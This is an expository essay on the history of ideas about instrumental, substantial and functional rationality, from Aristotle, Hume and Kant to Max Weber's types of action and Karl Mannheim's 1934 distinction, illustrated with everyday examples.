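# Substantial, functional and instrumental rationality, and whether reasoning about means can be separated from the choice of goals

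## Means, ends and reason before 1900

In 1934 the sociologist Karl Mannheim distinguished two kinds of rationality. People show substantial rationality when they understand for themselves how things stand and what they are doing about it. A series of actions has functional rationality when it is organised towards a set end, whether or not the people who carry it out understand it. Philosophers and economists have mostly used the word for a third kind, instrumental rationality, which is the choice of suitable means to whatever ends a person has. People have long argued about whether anyone can say what good reasoning about means is, or why people should bother with it, without first judging the ends. That argument is far older than Mannheim's distinction and concerns a different matter. Three of its main positions date from before 1800.

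Suppose a man crosses town to collect a free calendar from a garage. He has no use for it, since he already has two in his kitchen and will put this one in a drawer. But he plans the trip well, phoning the garage to check that they have one left and taking the bus that avoids the roadworks, and he is home by ten. The phone call and the bus ride are means, things he does because they help to bring about something else. Having the calendar is his end. If he wanted it to please an aunt who collects calendars, having it would also be a means. But he just wants to have it, which makes having it a final end, something he pursues for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines its subject as the adoption of suitable means to one's ends. The man does very well by that standard, though most people would still think he had wasted his morning.

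### Deliberation and the right end

The vocabulary of means and ends goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, a work of the fourth century BC on how to live well. Aristotle begins by observing that every art has its end, such as health for medicine, a vessel for shipbuilding and victory for strategy. In Book III he separates wish from choice. We wish for ends, and can wish even for impossible things such as living for ever, but we choose only what we think we can do. Deliberation leads from the wish to the choice, and Aristotle writes that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor does not deliberate whether to heal, nor an orator whether to persuade. Each assumes the end and works backwards from it. If several means would serve, the person deliberating asks which is easiest and best. If only one would, he asks how to get that, and then how to get whatever it requires,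 until he reaches something he can do at once. Aristotle compares this procedure to the analysis of a geometrical construction, because the last step in the search is the first step in the doing.

Taken alone, the chapter makes Aristotle sound like an instrumentalist, someone who holds that all reasoning about action is reasoning about means. Elijah Millgram (1995) notes in *Was Hume a Humean?* that Aurel Kolnai, a twentieth-century critic of this view, attributed it to Aristotle. But "means" may be too narrow a word. In another English translation, choice concerns "what brings about ends", and one thing can help bring about another by being part of it, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata. On that reading, someone who asks what a good life consists of is still deliberating about what contributes to an end, even when considering friendship as a part of that life rather than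 a tool for achieving it.

Book VI of the Nicomachean Ethics is the larger obstacle to reading Aristotle as separating reasoning about means from the choice of ends. There he describes practical wisdom, the intellectual virtue concerned with action, as the ability to deliberate well about the good life in general, whereas a doctor's skill concerns only health. A clever bad man will get what he set out to get, so in a sense he has deliberated correctly, "but he will have got for himself a great evil." Deliberation that is excellent without qualification therefore needs the right end as well as the right manner and time. Aristotle uses a separate word, cleverness, for the bare ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. He praises it if the goal is noble and calls it "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. He also contrasts practical wisdom with craft. A craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose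 is better at his craft than one who makes it unknowingly, but someone who acts foolishly on purpose is, if anything, further from practical wisdom than someone who does so unknowingly.

Aristotle is less clear about how the wise person comes to have the right end. He thinks deliberation must start from something not itself deliberated about, since otherwise it would never stop. In one chapter of Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he seems to credit practical wisdom with a true grasp of the end, although the sentence can also be read as saying that it grasps what conduces to the end. Three chapters later, he says that moral virtue sets the target and practical wisdom finds the way to it. The two passages fit together loosely at best, but neither allows for a practically wise person with bad ends, because Aristotle holds that wickedness deceives people about the starting points of their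 reasoning. He also doesn't think that every action has to serve some further product. He writes that good action is its own end, and a later form of this idea appears in what the sociologist Max Weber would call value-rational action. The man with the calendar is clever in Aristotle's sense but has given no sign of being wise.

### Can a desire be unreasonable?

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume denied that reason gives us any grasp of ends. He opposed the old view that reason and passion are in combat and that reason ought to win. He used "passion" to cover desires and aversions as well as emotions.

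Hume argues first that there are two kinds of reasoning, and that neither moves anyone by itself. We trace relations among ideas, as in arithmetic, or we learn from experience what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. If he cared nothing about the debt, the total would not move him to act. Likewise, knowing that one thing causes another cannot concern us if we are indifferent to both. The impulse comes from the desire, and reasoning only directs it. Since only a contrary impulse can check an impulse, reason cannot oppose a passion either. This is the basis of Hume's famous claim that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

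Hume also argues that a passion cannot be true or false because, unlike a belief, it does not represent how things are. Being angry is a state, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. He concludes that people can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or when it leads someone to choose means that will not produce the end. Correcting a false belief removes the passion that rests on it. If I long for a fruit because I think it is delicious, the longing stops once you convince me that it is not.

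Hume writes that it is "not contrary to reason" for him to want the whole world destroyed rather than have his finger scratched, or to accept his own ruin so that a stranger avoids some slight discomfort. He treats the monstrously selfish preference and the absurdly generous one alike. Someone could know exactly what the end of the world would involve and how little a scratch hurts, and still prefer to keep his finger whole. He would have made no mistake that an argument about the facts could correct. His preference could still be harmful, and others could still condemn it. On Hume's account, other feelings hold most people back from such a preference. He lists benevolence and kindness to children among the calm passions, which disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason. A decade later, in *Sources of Morals*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry*, Hume traced the preference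 for useful over harmful tendencies to a feeling for the happiness of mankind.

Writers on rationality now use "Humean" as a label for instrumentalism, but Hume may not have been an instrumentalist himself. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, define practical reason as the capacity to settle by reflection what one is to do. Instrumentalists believe in one kind of practical reasoning, from ends to means, and hold that a person who wants the end but refuses the means is irrational. Millgram argues that the Hume of the *Treatise* did not believe in practical reasoning at all. If reasoning never produces a decision, it cannot produce the decision to take the means. Millgram gives the case of someone who wants a persimmon, works out that there is one on top of the refrigerator and, with no competing desire, feels no inclination to fetch it. An instrumentalist has to call this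 person irrational, but Millgram's Hume would only find the person's psychology unusual.

The wording of the *Treatise* supports Millgram. Hume does list badly chosen means as one way for a passion to be unreasonable, but a few lines later he withdraws the concession, saying that strictly speaking only the judgement is unreasonable, never the passion. His rule also fails as a theory of instrumental rationality, as two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. In one, from the philosopher John Broome, a hotel guest knows that the building is on fire and that the window is the only way out. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false belief, yet he plainly fails to take the means to his end. In the other, a driver who intends to get to Memphis takes a highway that he wrongly believes goes there. His choice fits his end,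 given what he believes. By Hume's rule, the driver is unreasonable and the guest is not.

The sceptical reading is disputed. Kieran Setiya published objections to it in 2004, and Millgram himself finds the second *Enquiry* more instrumentalist. He explains the difference by arguing that the slave passage depended on Hume's early theory of ideas as something like mental pictures, which differ only in what they depict and how vivid they are. That theory had no place for a desire that represented its object. Hume later withdrew the claim about vividness, and few philosophers now accept the rest. Instrumentalists therefore need their own arguments, whatever Hume believed.

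### Willing the end and willing the means

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant treated the link between ends and means as a command of reason. An imperative, in his sense, is an "ought" addressed to someone who might not comply, so a perfectly good will would need none. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as a means to something one wills or might will, while a categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself, without reference to any other end.

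Kant called some hypothetical imperatives rules of skill, which state how to achieve an end regardless of its merit. The physician's instructions for curing a patient and the poisoner's for killing him are "to this extent of equal worth", because each achieves its aim perfectly. Parents cannot know what ends their children will take up, so they have them learn a great many skills, but Kant warned that they commonly neglect to teach them to judge which ends are worth having.

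Kant thought it nearly too obvious to discuss why anyone should obey a rule of skill. Whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, "insofar as reason has decisive influence on his actions". He calls this analytic, meaning that willing the means is already part of willing the end. To will an effect, rather than merely wish for it, is to think of oneself as bringing it about, and so as using whatever means that takes. His example is bisecting a line. A person has to learn from geometry that this requires drawing two arcs from the line's endpoints. But someone who knows that only this will work, and who completely wills the result, also wills the drawing of the arcs without needing any further geometry.

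If willing an end always included willing the means, nobody could fail to will the means to their ends, and the guest on the windowsill could never have intended to live. Kant avoids this with the clause about reason's influence, which implies that a fully rational person wills the means and the rest of us ought to. His wording needs another small change, which Christine Korsgaard proposed in 1997, because a person can coherently neglect a means they have never heard of. Under the resulting instrumental principle, whoever intends an end must also intend the means they believe necessary to it.

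Kant saw two limits to the principle that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means. First, the principle needs a definite end, and happiness, the end that everybody has, is not definite. Someone who wills wealth may bring envy and worry on himself, and someone who wills a long life may get a long misery. Prudence can therefore only advise. Second, a hypothetical imperative binds people only while they keep the end, because "we can always be rid of the precept if we give up the aim".

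A person cannot escape the categorical imperative by giving up an end. It requires people to act only on maxims, the principles behind their actions, that they could at the same time will as universal law. This makes people's aims subject to reason as well as their methods, so the poisoner's faultless method does not justify his act. It is much less clear that the categorical imperative forbids anyone to fetch a useless calendar. The two imperatives can also seem to conflict, because if the poisoner wills his victim's death but hesitates over the necessary dose, the hypothetical imperative appears to require what the categorical imperative forbids.

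### Three meanings of "separable"

The question of whether reasoning about means can be separated from the choice of goals can be understood in at least three ways, and much of the disagreement comes from people answering different versions of it.

Reasoning about means may be separable by definition from the choice of goals, because we can specify what a good choice of means is without judging the ends. In the calendar trip, anyone can check the plan against the timetable without having an opinion on calendars. Aristotle's cleverness and Kant's rules of skill both presuppose a similar separation. A taxi would have been faster but more expensive than the bus, and whether it would have been a worse choice depends on what else the man wants to do with his money. Assessing the plan therefore requires considering more of his ends, but we can still take them as given, so this complication does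 not refute the claim.

To call reasoning about means separable in authority is to make the stronger claim that people are bound to take the means to their ends, whatever those ends are worth. Suppose the man still intends to get the calendar but will not get up from the sofa to catch the bus. One sensible answer is that he ought to forget the calendar rather than get up. Jonathan Way remarks in *Instrumental Rationality* that one ought not to take the means to an end if doing so would be wicked or crazy, although it is natural to think that anyone with an end ought to take the means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a starker case, a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button fits his other attitudes perfectly, but if our reasons depend on what is of value, he ought not to form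 it.

A defender of the demand's authority can reply that something is wrong with the man on the sofa besides his choice of errand, and that the same thing would be wrong with a physician who intended to cure a patient but would not fetch the medicine. This reply has force, but it shows only that the man's attitudes clash. He could end the clash by dropping the errand, so the reply does not show that he ought to catch the bus. Hume, as Millgram reads him, would reject the demand's authority for a different reason. He would say that no conclusion of reason binds anyone's will, whether or not the errand is worth running.

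Reasoning about means is separable from the choice of goals in practice if a mind can be very good at finding means while having almost any final ends. One competent man with one odd wish is weak evidence for this. Much more advanced planning requires foresight and a sense of what else the time could be used for, and perhaps anyone with enough of both would notice that the calendar is useless and stop wanting it. Hume's account suggests otherwise, because once all a man's beliefs are true, further reasoning has nothing left to correct and the wish can remain. Yet Hume also traces many human desires to instincts "originally implanted in our natures". Finding out which ends accompany which abilities therefore requires studying minds, since a definition of "rational" will not settle it.

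A neighbour who watches the man set off could consistently believe that his plan is faultless, that he has no reason to carry it out, and that no one much cleverer would still want what he is after. She could also drop only the third belief and accept that a brilliant planner might spend a lifetime pursuing goals he had no reason to pursue.

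## Weber's kinds of rational action, 1904–1920

The German sociologist Max Weber wanted to explain what people do, whereas Aristotle and Kant asked how people ought to reason about what to do. He thought that an explanation had to start from what an action means to the person who performs it, so he sorted motives into kinds, two of which he called rational. His interest in rational conduct goes back at least to *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), a study of how religious belief shaped economic life. His definitions come from *Economy and Society*, which grew out of his contributions to a handbook of economics and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, appeared only after his death.

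### Four people and a beggar

Suppose four people each drop a coin into a beggar's cup outside a church. One does it every Sunday and hardly notices. Another sees the man shivering and gives in a rush of pity. A third believes that God commands charity, and would give even if she expected the coin to do no good. The last is standing for the town council and thinks a coin is a cheap way to impress the voters on the steps.

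Weber has a type for each of them in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the older English translation of the first part of *Economy and Society*. The Sunday giver's action is traditional because it comes from long habit, and the pitying giver's is affectual because it comes from emotion. The believer's action is value-rational because she acts from a conscious belief that a way of behaving has absolute worth for its own sake, whatever its prospects of success. The candidate's is instrumentally rational because he forms expectations about how things and other people will behave, and uses them to attain ends he has chosen and thought about. Weber placed most everyday behaviour near the traditional type and warned that pure cases of any type would be very unusual.

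Weber's instrumentally rational action covers more than instrumental rationality in the usual sense, because it requires a person to weigh "the end, the means, and the secondary results". Summaries of Weber often leave out the weighing of ends and describe only a search for the best means to a goal. For example, a farmer who wants to drain a wet field compares open ditches with buried pipes, and notices that either would send water onto his neighbour's meadow and start a quarrel. He also asks whether a dry field matters more to him than sending his daughter to school, since he cannot afford both. If he chooses the school, he gives up the end he started with but still acts in an instrumentally rational way by Weber's definition. The English label, from a 1968 translation, makes this easy to miss. Weber's own word, *zweckrational*, means something closer to "rational as to purpose".

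Weber allows the farmer two ways to decide that the school matters more. The farmer may appeal to an absolute value, such as a conviction that parents owe their children an education, in which case Weber regards his action as instrumentally rational only in its choice of means. Or he may take all his wants as given, rank them by urgency and satisfy them in that order as far as his money goes, as economists of the time supposed consumers do. He then compares his ends with one another without asking whether any of them is worth having. Weber's instrumentally rational person therefore does weigh ends, but he has to rely on wants he simply has or on values he holds on other grounds. Weber adds that action with no relation at all to fundamental values is "essentially only a limiting case".

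### Acting whatever the result

Value-rational action, such as keeping a vow, and affectual action, such as hitting out in anger, are both done for their own sake and not for a further result. Weber calls the vow-keeper rational because she has worked out which value governs her conduct and plans the details consistently around it. His examples are people who act on their convictions about duty, honour, beauty, a religious call, loyalty or a "cause", regardless of the consequences for themselves. Aristotle had also said that good action is its own end, but Weber did not require the value to be a good one.

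From the instrumental standpoint, Weber writes, absolute values are always irrational, and the more absolute the value, the more irrational the action. For example, a witness may know that her truthful evidence will help convict an innocent friend. If she thinks honesty matters a good deal, she weighs it against the friend's years in prison and may decide to lie. If it matters more to her, she will tell the truth unless the sentence is very long. But if she holds that one must never lie, neither the length of the sentence nor any other consequence will change her decision. She no longer weighs side effects and competing ends, as instrumental rationality requires. Weber does not call this a mistake, and she could reply that the candidate on the church steps has missed the point of charity.

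The social theorist Jon Elster puts this in the terms of modern economics in his chapter of Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000). He suggests that value-rational people have lexicographic preferences, which rank options the way a dictionary orders words, looking at the second letter only when the first letters match. The witness ranks every outcome in which she is honest above every outcome in which she lies, and she considers prison sentences only when choosing between two honest answers. Such preferences can be consistent, so an economist who requires only consistency has no reason to call her irrational.

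In *Weber on social action, rationality, & political ethics*, Weintraub (2005) thinks Weber often has a slightly different contrast in mind, between a single absolute end and many ends that people must weigh against each other. This fits the witness and the farmer, but it can't be the whole distinction, because Weber also describes pure economic theory as a model of strictly rational people with a single end, the greatest economic advantage. Those people are not being faithful to anything, since they would change course as soon as another course became more profitable.

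The two rational types can also combine in one action. Elster imagines a man who learns that someone insulted his sister while he was away. He regards revenge as an unconditional duty, but he has to find the offender first and may do so with great cunning. Elster also notices that Weber comes close, in one passage, to equating instrumental rationality with self-interest. The definition does not require self-interest. A donor who compares charities to see where her money will do most good weighs means and results as carefully as the candidate did.

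### Following a plan without sharing its aim

Weber gave rational action a special place in his method because he thought we understand people best when they choose suitable means on the basis of the facts. Their ultimate ends, he thought, may be so different from ours that we have to accept them as given. A historian may therefore follow every step of a zealot's plan without understanding the zeal. Weber's method applies to research the claim that reasoning about means can be defined separately from the choice of goals. To explain a stock exchange panic, he suggested first working out how the traders would have acted without fear, then using fear to account for the difference. He denied that this method required him to believe that people are mostly rational.

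The method assumes that there is always one rational course to compare with, which Elster doubts. In one of Weber's examples, the war of 1866 between Prussia and Austria, the historian has to work out what the Prussian commander, Moltke, and the Austrian commander, Benedek, would each have done with full knowledge of both sides' situations. But Moltke's best move depended on what he expected Benedek to do, and Benedek was guessing about Moltke in the same way. Such guessing can have several reasonable outcomes, or none that stands out.

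Elster also complains that Weber seldom asks whether the beliefs behind an action are reasonable. Weber treated certain Protestant sects as models of rational conduct. Their members believed that God had already decided whom to save and that no effort could change his decision. Yet they worked hard and methodically, because this made them feel certain that they were among the saved. Elster finds this plainly irrational, since they were producing a sign of salvation as though the sign could affect whether they were saved. Weber could answer that they wanted certainty and got it, so the means did suit the end. But someone who works in order to look saved has little reason to treat that work as evidence of salvation, and a person who noticed this would lose the certainty.

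### The price of grain

Later in *Economy and Society*, Weber introduces the terms formal and substantive rationality. Readers easily confuse them with his types of action, but they describe economic life, not a person's motives. An economy is formally rational to the extent that people can, and do, calculate in numbers how to provide for needs. It is substantively rational to the extent that it provides some group of people with goods, as judged by some set of ultimate values. Elster points out that substantive rationality is not value-rationality on a larger scale. A value-rational person disregards results, whereas anyone who applies a substantive standard to an economy judges it by its results.

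Suppose a merchant holds 100 sacks of grain after a bad harvest. Each cost him 6 marks, including storage. A distiller offers 12 marks a sack for all of them. Fifty poor families need two sacks each to get through the winter, but they can pay only 7 marks a sack.

| | Sale to the distiller | Sale to the families |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts | 1,200 marks | 700 marks |
| Cost of the grain | 600 marks | 600 marks |
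| Profit | 600 marks | 100 marks |
| Families with enough grain | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The merchant makes 500 marks more by selling to the distiller, but that sale is a disaster by the standard that everyone should have enough to eat. His reckoning is formally rational because he can work out both sales to the last mark, not because one earns more. But the families' hunger enters his calculation only as the 7 marks they can pay. Weber makes the same point about markets in general. Producers respond to wants that people can pay for, so the distribution of money strongly affects what they make and for whom.

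Need is only one possible standard. Weber mentions social justice and equality, but also the preservation of a class hierarchy and the power of a state, particularly in war. A government preparing a military campaign might want the grain for its cavalry horses and regard both of the merchant's possible sales as failures. Because there are unlimited possible standards, calling an economy substantively irrational means little unless one names the values used to judge it.

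Exact accounts can still help people who care more about need than about profit. If the town council paid the merchant 5 marks for every sack he sold to a family, he would earn as much from the families as from the distiller. The council would then know that feeding the families costs 500 marks. Weber thought that nobody could make such comparisons accurately across a whole economy without real market prices, and that plans to run an economy by counting physical quantities would fail for this reason. He discussed the economist Otto Neurath's version of such plans. But he did not think that he had refuted socialism. People who wanted it for ethical reasons would have to accept certain drawbacks, and he thought no science could decide whether they should.

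### Warring gods

Weber had defended this limit in *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave at the University of Munich in 1917. He meant "science" to include history and economics as well as physics. A scholar can tell the council what the subsidy will cost and what else it is likely to cause. For example, merchants might hold back next year's grain in the hope of a larger subsidy. The scholar can also test a councillor's position for consistency. A councillor who supports the subsidy because nobody should go hungry for lack of money will find it hard to refuse the families in the next village. Weber compared taking a stand to serving one god and offending another, and he thought a good teacher could help people see which god they were serving.

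But according to Weber, no scholar can show her which god she ought to serve. Engineers seldom have this difficulty, because they usually start from an end that someone else has set. Doctors assume that they should preserve life and reduce suffering, but they cannot learn from medicine when a life is worth living. Weber's hardest case is the Sermon on the Mount, with its command not to resist evil. Others may believe that anyone who fails to resist evil shares responsibility for it. Weber thought that each of us has to choose between these two ethics, and that the choice cannot be settled by proof.

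Weber also did not think that a scholar could require anyone to take the means to an end. If a person believes she must reject the only means to her end, she has to choose between the two, and a teacher can only make her face that choice. Like Kant, Weber thus leaves her free to give up the end.

Some of Weber's colleagues objected that teachers cannot keep their own values out of their lectures. Weber admitted that teachers might not entirely succeed, but replied that they still had a duty to try, just as scholars should keep looking for the truth even though they make mistakes about facts. This is a good reply to that objection, but it does not support his deeper claim that ultimate values are irreconcilable. He defends that claim largely with examples, such as the fact that something can be true without being beautiful, holy or good. The examples show that there are several values, but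 not that every way of choosing between them is equally reasonable, and the philosophers Max Horkheimer and Jürgen Habermas later criticised Weber for conceding too much on this point. Weber did apply the limit to his own profession, saying that nobody could prove that scientific knowledge is worth having and that he affirmed its worth by doing the work.

### Money, trams and sacrifices

In the same lecture, Weber remarked that most people who ride a streetcar have no idea what makes it move. They count on it to run and plan their day accordingly. A hunter who depends on simple tools knows far more about them than the passengers know about the streetcar. Weber thought the change was that the passengers believe they could find out how it works if they wished.

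Mannheim (1934), in *Rational and Irrational Elements in Contemporary Society*, named Weber, the German sociologist Georg Simmel and the Italian economist and sociologist Vilfredo Pareto among the writers on rationality who had been most useful to sociologists. Mannheim observed that Weber used the word "rationality" in many senses. In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), Simmel had examined how the use of money makes people's conduct more calculating, and described how money, which is useful only as a means, can become something people want for its own sake.

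Pareto distinguished logical from non-logical actions. An action is logical only if the means suit the end both in the mind of the person acting and in the judgement of someone who knows more. Greek sailors rowed and sacrificed to Poseidon, believing that both would help them cross the sea, but only the rowing was logical in Pareto's sense. Weber was readier to judge such people by their own beliefs. He allowed that the healing methods of people who believe in spirits might be rational given their own assumptions.

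## Mannheim's substantial and functional rationality, 1934–1940

Mannheim presented his distinction in a lecture in London on 7 March 1934, in memory of the English sociologist L. T. Hobhouse. He had been in England for less than two years. Morgan (2025) describes in *The intellectual odyssey of Karl Mannheim* how Mannheim left Budapest for Germany after the failed Hungarian revolution of 1919, then lost his post at Frankfurt in 1933 under the Nazis' racial policies. The London School of Economics hired him as a lecturer.

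Mannheim began with a street corner in a large city, where a wheelbarrow, a horse-drawn carriage, cars and buses pass while an aeroplane flies overhead. Then the pilot drops bombs and kills everyone below. Mannheim thought that the pilot was using the newest machine in the scene to satisfy ancient impulses, and that people's technical knowledge had grown much faster than their moral qualities and their understanding of how society works. Earlier societies had survived with ignorant subjects because a ruler and a small group around him made the decisions. Mannheim thought that industrial societies could not, since the masses now took part in politics and the economies of different countries depended on one another. He wanted to know which social conditions make people more or less rational, so he had to define "rational".

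### Organised towards an end

When people say that a firm has "rationalised" its factory, they are describing its organisation rather than praising anyone's thoughts. The firm has organised a series of actions to reach an end fixed in advance, so that each action has a function. Mannheim calls this functional rationality and gives two criteria for it. The actions must be organised towards a given end, and an outside observer must be able to calculate them, meaning that he can rely on them in his own plans. For example, a grocer can promise customers fresh fish on Friday without knowing anything about railways, because the trains from the coast run to a timetable.

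Functional rationality is a weaker requirement than choosing good means. Mannheim calls a series of actions optimal if it reaches its end with the least effort, but says a series can be functionally rational without being optimal. For example, a ministry might pass every application for a building permit through nine offices when three would do. If each office has its part in issuing the permit, and builders can predict when their permits will arrive, the procedure is functionally rational. It is still a poor choice of means, so someone could call it instrumentally irrational without contradicting Mannheim.

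The end does not have to be rational either. Mannheim's example is an ascetic who seeks redemption and arranges his exercises to reach a state of ecstasy. He might fast for a week, go without sleep for two nights and then pray until morning. Mannheim considers this means of salvation irrational but still counts the exercises as functionally rational, because each exercise has its place in the series. An observer can check this without sharing the ascetic's faith or judging his end, as with the planning of the trip for the useless calendar. Functional rationality can therefore be defined separately from the choice of goals.

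An action is therefore functionally rational only as part of a series of actions directed at some end. Mannheim imagines a diplomatic corps carrying out a coordinated plan when one of its attachés has a nervous breakdown and acts against the plan. But the War Ministry can disrupt the plan just as badly by pursuing an equally careful one of its own. If the diplomats offer a neighbouring country concessions while the ministry moves troops to the border to frighten it, the diplomats and the ministry are each acting in a way that is functionally irrational from the other's standpoint. To decide which of them should give way, somebody would have to say what the country was trying to achieve, and the definition of functional rationality doesn't determine that.

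Mannheim counts actions as functionally rational even if nobody planned how they fit together. He includes traditional societies, because custom gives each action a place and makes it predictable. Weber kept traditional action separate from his two rational types. Mannheim's extension also does not fit easily with his own definition, since villagers may bring in the harvest in the same order every year without anyone having set an end for that order. Their actions are then calculable, but less clearly organised towards a given end.

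An activity can also be well organised for its purpose but unpredictable. A night watchman may throw dice to choose his route so that thieves cannot learn it, and then nobody can predict where he will be at two o'clock. A defender of Mannheim could answer that the watchman's employer can still count on him to be somewhere in the building until dawn, and needs to know no more than that. I think this answer works, but it makes calculability depend on who is observing and what they want to do with the information.

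### Two meanings of "substantial"

Mannheim first defines substantial rationality as thinking and understanding of any kind. Its opposite, substantial irrationality, covers instincts, impulses, wishes and feelings. By this definition, someone adding up a bill is substantially rational, and so is someone working out a theory of comets, even if the theory is hopeless.

Three pages later, in a footnote, Mannheim describes substantial rationality as the ability to act judiciously in a situation based on one's own insight into how its facts are related. He also calls it the capacity to form independent opinions and judgements. This is much narrower than thinking, because a person can think hard about matters that someone else has chosen and explained to him.

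Mannheim's best-known example works only with the narrower meaning of substantial rationality, which requires insight into what is going on. He considers the objection that his two kinds of rationality are really one, since somebody must have thought out any organised series of actions and the people who carry it out must also be thinking. He replies that a common soldier may perform such a series exactly without having "the faintest notion" of its final aim or of what each movement contributes to it. Suppose a private has orders to light forty fires at a crossroads and leave before dawn. He counts the fires and watches the time, so he is thinking, but he does not know that the fires are meant to convince the enemy that a regiment has camped there for the night. If any thinking counted as substantial rationality, the private would be substantially rational and the example would not answer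 the objection.

*Mannheim, Marx, and Ideology*, a McGraw Hill textbook summary, keeps only the broad meaning of Mannheim's distinction, that one kind of rationality deals with thinking and the other with action. It also changes "substantial" to "substantive", which makes the idea easy to confuse with Weber's substantive rationality, a way of judging economies.

Neither meaning of substantial rationality consists in choosing the right goals. A man who realises before his neighbours do that the local bank will fail can warn them, or he can buy their houses cheaply when they need cash. He acts on his own insight either way. Both choices can count as acting "judiciously", because Mannheim bases the judgement on the facts of the situation and does not mention the worth of the end. He also classes wishes as irrational, and in his opening he lists moral qualities and rational insight as two separate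 things that have fallen behind technical progress.

Mannheim hoped that insight and morality would grow together. He thought people were slowly learning to look further ahead and to take responsibility for more of what happened, and that this might eventually lead them to plan for the good of a whole society. But he did not assume that the people who understood society best would want what was good for it. He ended the lecture with a friend's question about who plans those who will plan society. His political answer was that nobody does. The planners would come from existing groups with their existing mentality, and a great deal would depend on which group controlled the machinery.

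Mannheim causes some confusion by applying the same two adjectives to morals in another passage. The functional side of morality consists of norms that keep a society running without friction, such as a rule that everyone should keep to the same side of the road. Its substantial side is the particular content of norms, which may be wholly irrational. A taboo on eating a certain animal, for example, may express only a group's traditions. Mannheim thought that modern societies tend to move such convictions into private life, and he described tolerance as the habit of keeping them out of public discussion. He calls these convictions substantial *ir*rationalities, so the passage does not support reading substantial rationality as reasoning about ultimate values.

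### Four people near a battlefield

A person may or may not understand a situation, and his actions may or may not belong to an organised series, so four combinations are possible. The private at the crossroads is an example of one, and the other three are easy to imagine.

| | Actions organised towards a set end | Actions not organised towards a set end |
|---|---|---|
| **Person understands the situation** | The staff officer who planned the false camp and is directing it | A villager who sees from a hill what the fires are for, but wanders about without deciding what to do |
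| **Person does not understand the situation** | The private who lights the fires | A family who wake to the sound of guns and run first one way, then another |

The private and the officer contribute to the same plan, which is no less functionally rational because only the officer understands it. But if the enemy left in the night, the private would keep lighting fires because he could not tell that they had become useless, and the officer would have to call him back. The villager would also see that the fires were useless, though he has no orders to change. But his understanding does him little good unless he acts on it, and the family might be better off following a sensible order that they did not understand.

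A person's place in the table depends on the activity. The private may run his own farm at home and fully understand what he is doing and why. The table also does not cover whether the war is worth fighting, a question the officer may never have considered.

### Fitting oneself to the plan

The private also has to stay awake, keep quiet and resist warming his hands for too long. Mannheim calls this control of one's impulses self-rationalisation, and thinks that people cannot carry out an organised series of actions without it. A soldier needs more of it than a huntsman, who has to act purposively only when shooting. In modern life Mannheim finds perhaps the highest degree of functional organisation in bureaucracies. Factories may prescribe a worker's movements more exactly, following the methods of the American engineer Frederick Taylor, but an official has his whole life laid out as a graded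 career. His superiors more or less expect him to adapt his thoughts and feelings to it. Mannheim also calls it self-rationalisation when people follow a prescribed technique of thinking or adopt the buying habits of those around them.

Self-observation goes further. People usually attend to the things they want to handle or change, and Mannheim thinks they notice themselves only when a plan fails and they have to ask what to do differently. A clerk who has twice been passed over for promotion might begin to wonder whether his superiors dislike the way he corrects them in meetings. If he then learns to keep quiet, self-observation has helped him to rationalise himself, and Mannheim stresses that it often has this use. He was arguing against romantic writers who thought that watching oneself kills spontaneity. In his view, it helps people cope with new situations in which an unreflective person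 would be lost. He expected to find more of it among those who often have to adapt, and gave the Jews as one example. By then he had himself had to start again in two countries.

In the doctoral philosophy thesis *Karl Mannheim and the Sociology of Intelligence*, Tverdota connects self-observation with substantial rationality, because someone who understands his situation can also reconsider his own part in it. The connection is plausible, though it does not always hold. The clerk may learn a good deal about his manner without learning what his department is for. He could also reflect further and decide that he does not want the career, but self-rationalisation does not require him to go that far.

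### Who gets to understand

Mannheim's two kinds of rationality matter to his account of politics because he thought industrialisation had greatly increased functional rationality, but not substantial rationality to nearly the same extent. He thought the few years before he wrote had shown that many people were wrong to expect a more organised society to produce citizens with better judgement.

Mannheim argues that as industry grows and the division of labour goes further, more of what people do becomes part of an organised series of actions. A few organisers plan these series, which relieves everyone else of the need to think, judge and take responsibility. The organisers become increasingly far-sighted because their work requires it, and this gives them a key position in society. The others gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves because they rarely need it. Insight therefore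 becomes concentrated among a few people, much as the ownership of factories had.

Mannheim used this to explain the appeal of dictators. A man who is used to having others think for him cannot repair the economy when it breaks down. He feels helpless, panics and looks for a leader who will decide for him. Mannheim compared him with people in early societies, who feared nature because they could not predict it. The modern man fears his own society, whose inflations and slumps are just as mysterious to him. Weber's streetcar passengers at least believed that they could find out how the car worked, but Mannheim's citizen no longer believes he can understand his society and has stopped trying.

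Mannheim thought that the earlier, more competitive phase of capitalism had been better for substantial rationality, because many small owners had to look ahead and bear the consequences of their own decisions. The owner of a small mill had to judge whether the price of flour would rise, and he lost his own money if he was wrong. But elsewhere in the lecture Mannheim says that these competitors had no insight into how society as a whole functioned, since each thought only about his own advantage. So the mill owner understood his own affairs much better than a factory hand did, but he did not necessarily understand inflation. Mannheim needs both kinds of understanding for his account of the crisis, but his history shows a decline only in people's understanding of their own affairs.

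He also described developments in the other direction. Trade unions taught workers to cooperate, for example, and large organisations made it easier for people to see how events in different parts of society affected one another. He warned that the concentration of insight was only one tendency among many. He also attributed the political disasters of the time to more than the loss of judgement. He thought that crowding people into cities, after their older social ties had dissolved, made them more open to suggestion, and that the state offered violent impulses an outlet because force still settled the most important political questions. These qualifications make the account more believable but harder to test, because almost any course of events would fit some combination of the tendencies.

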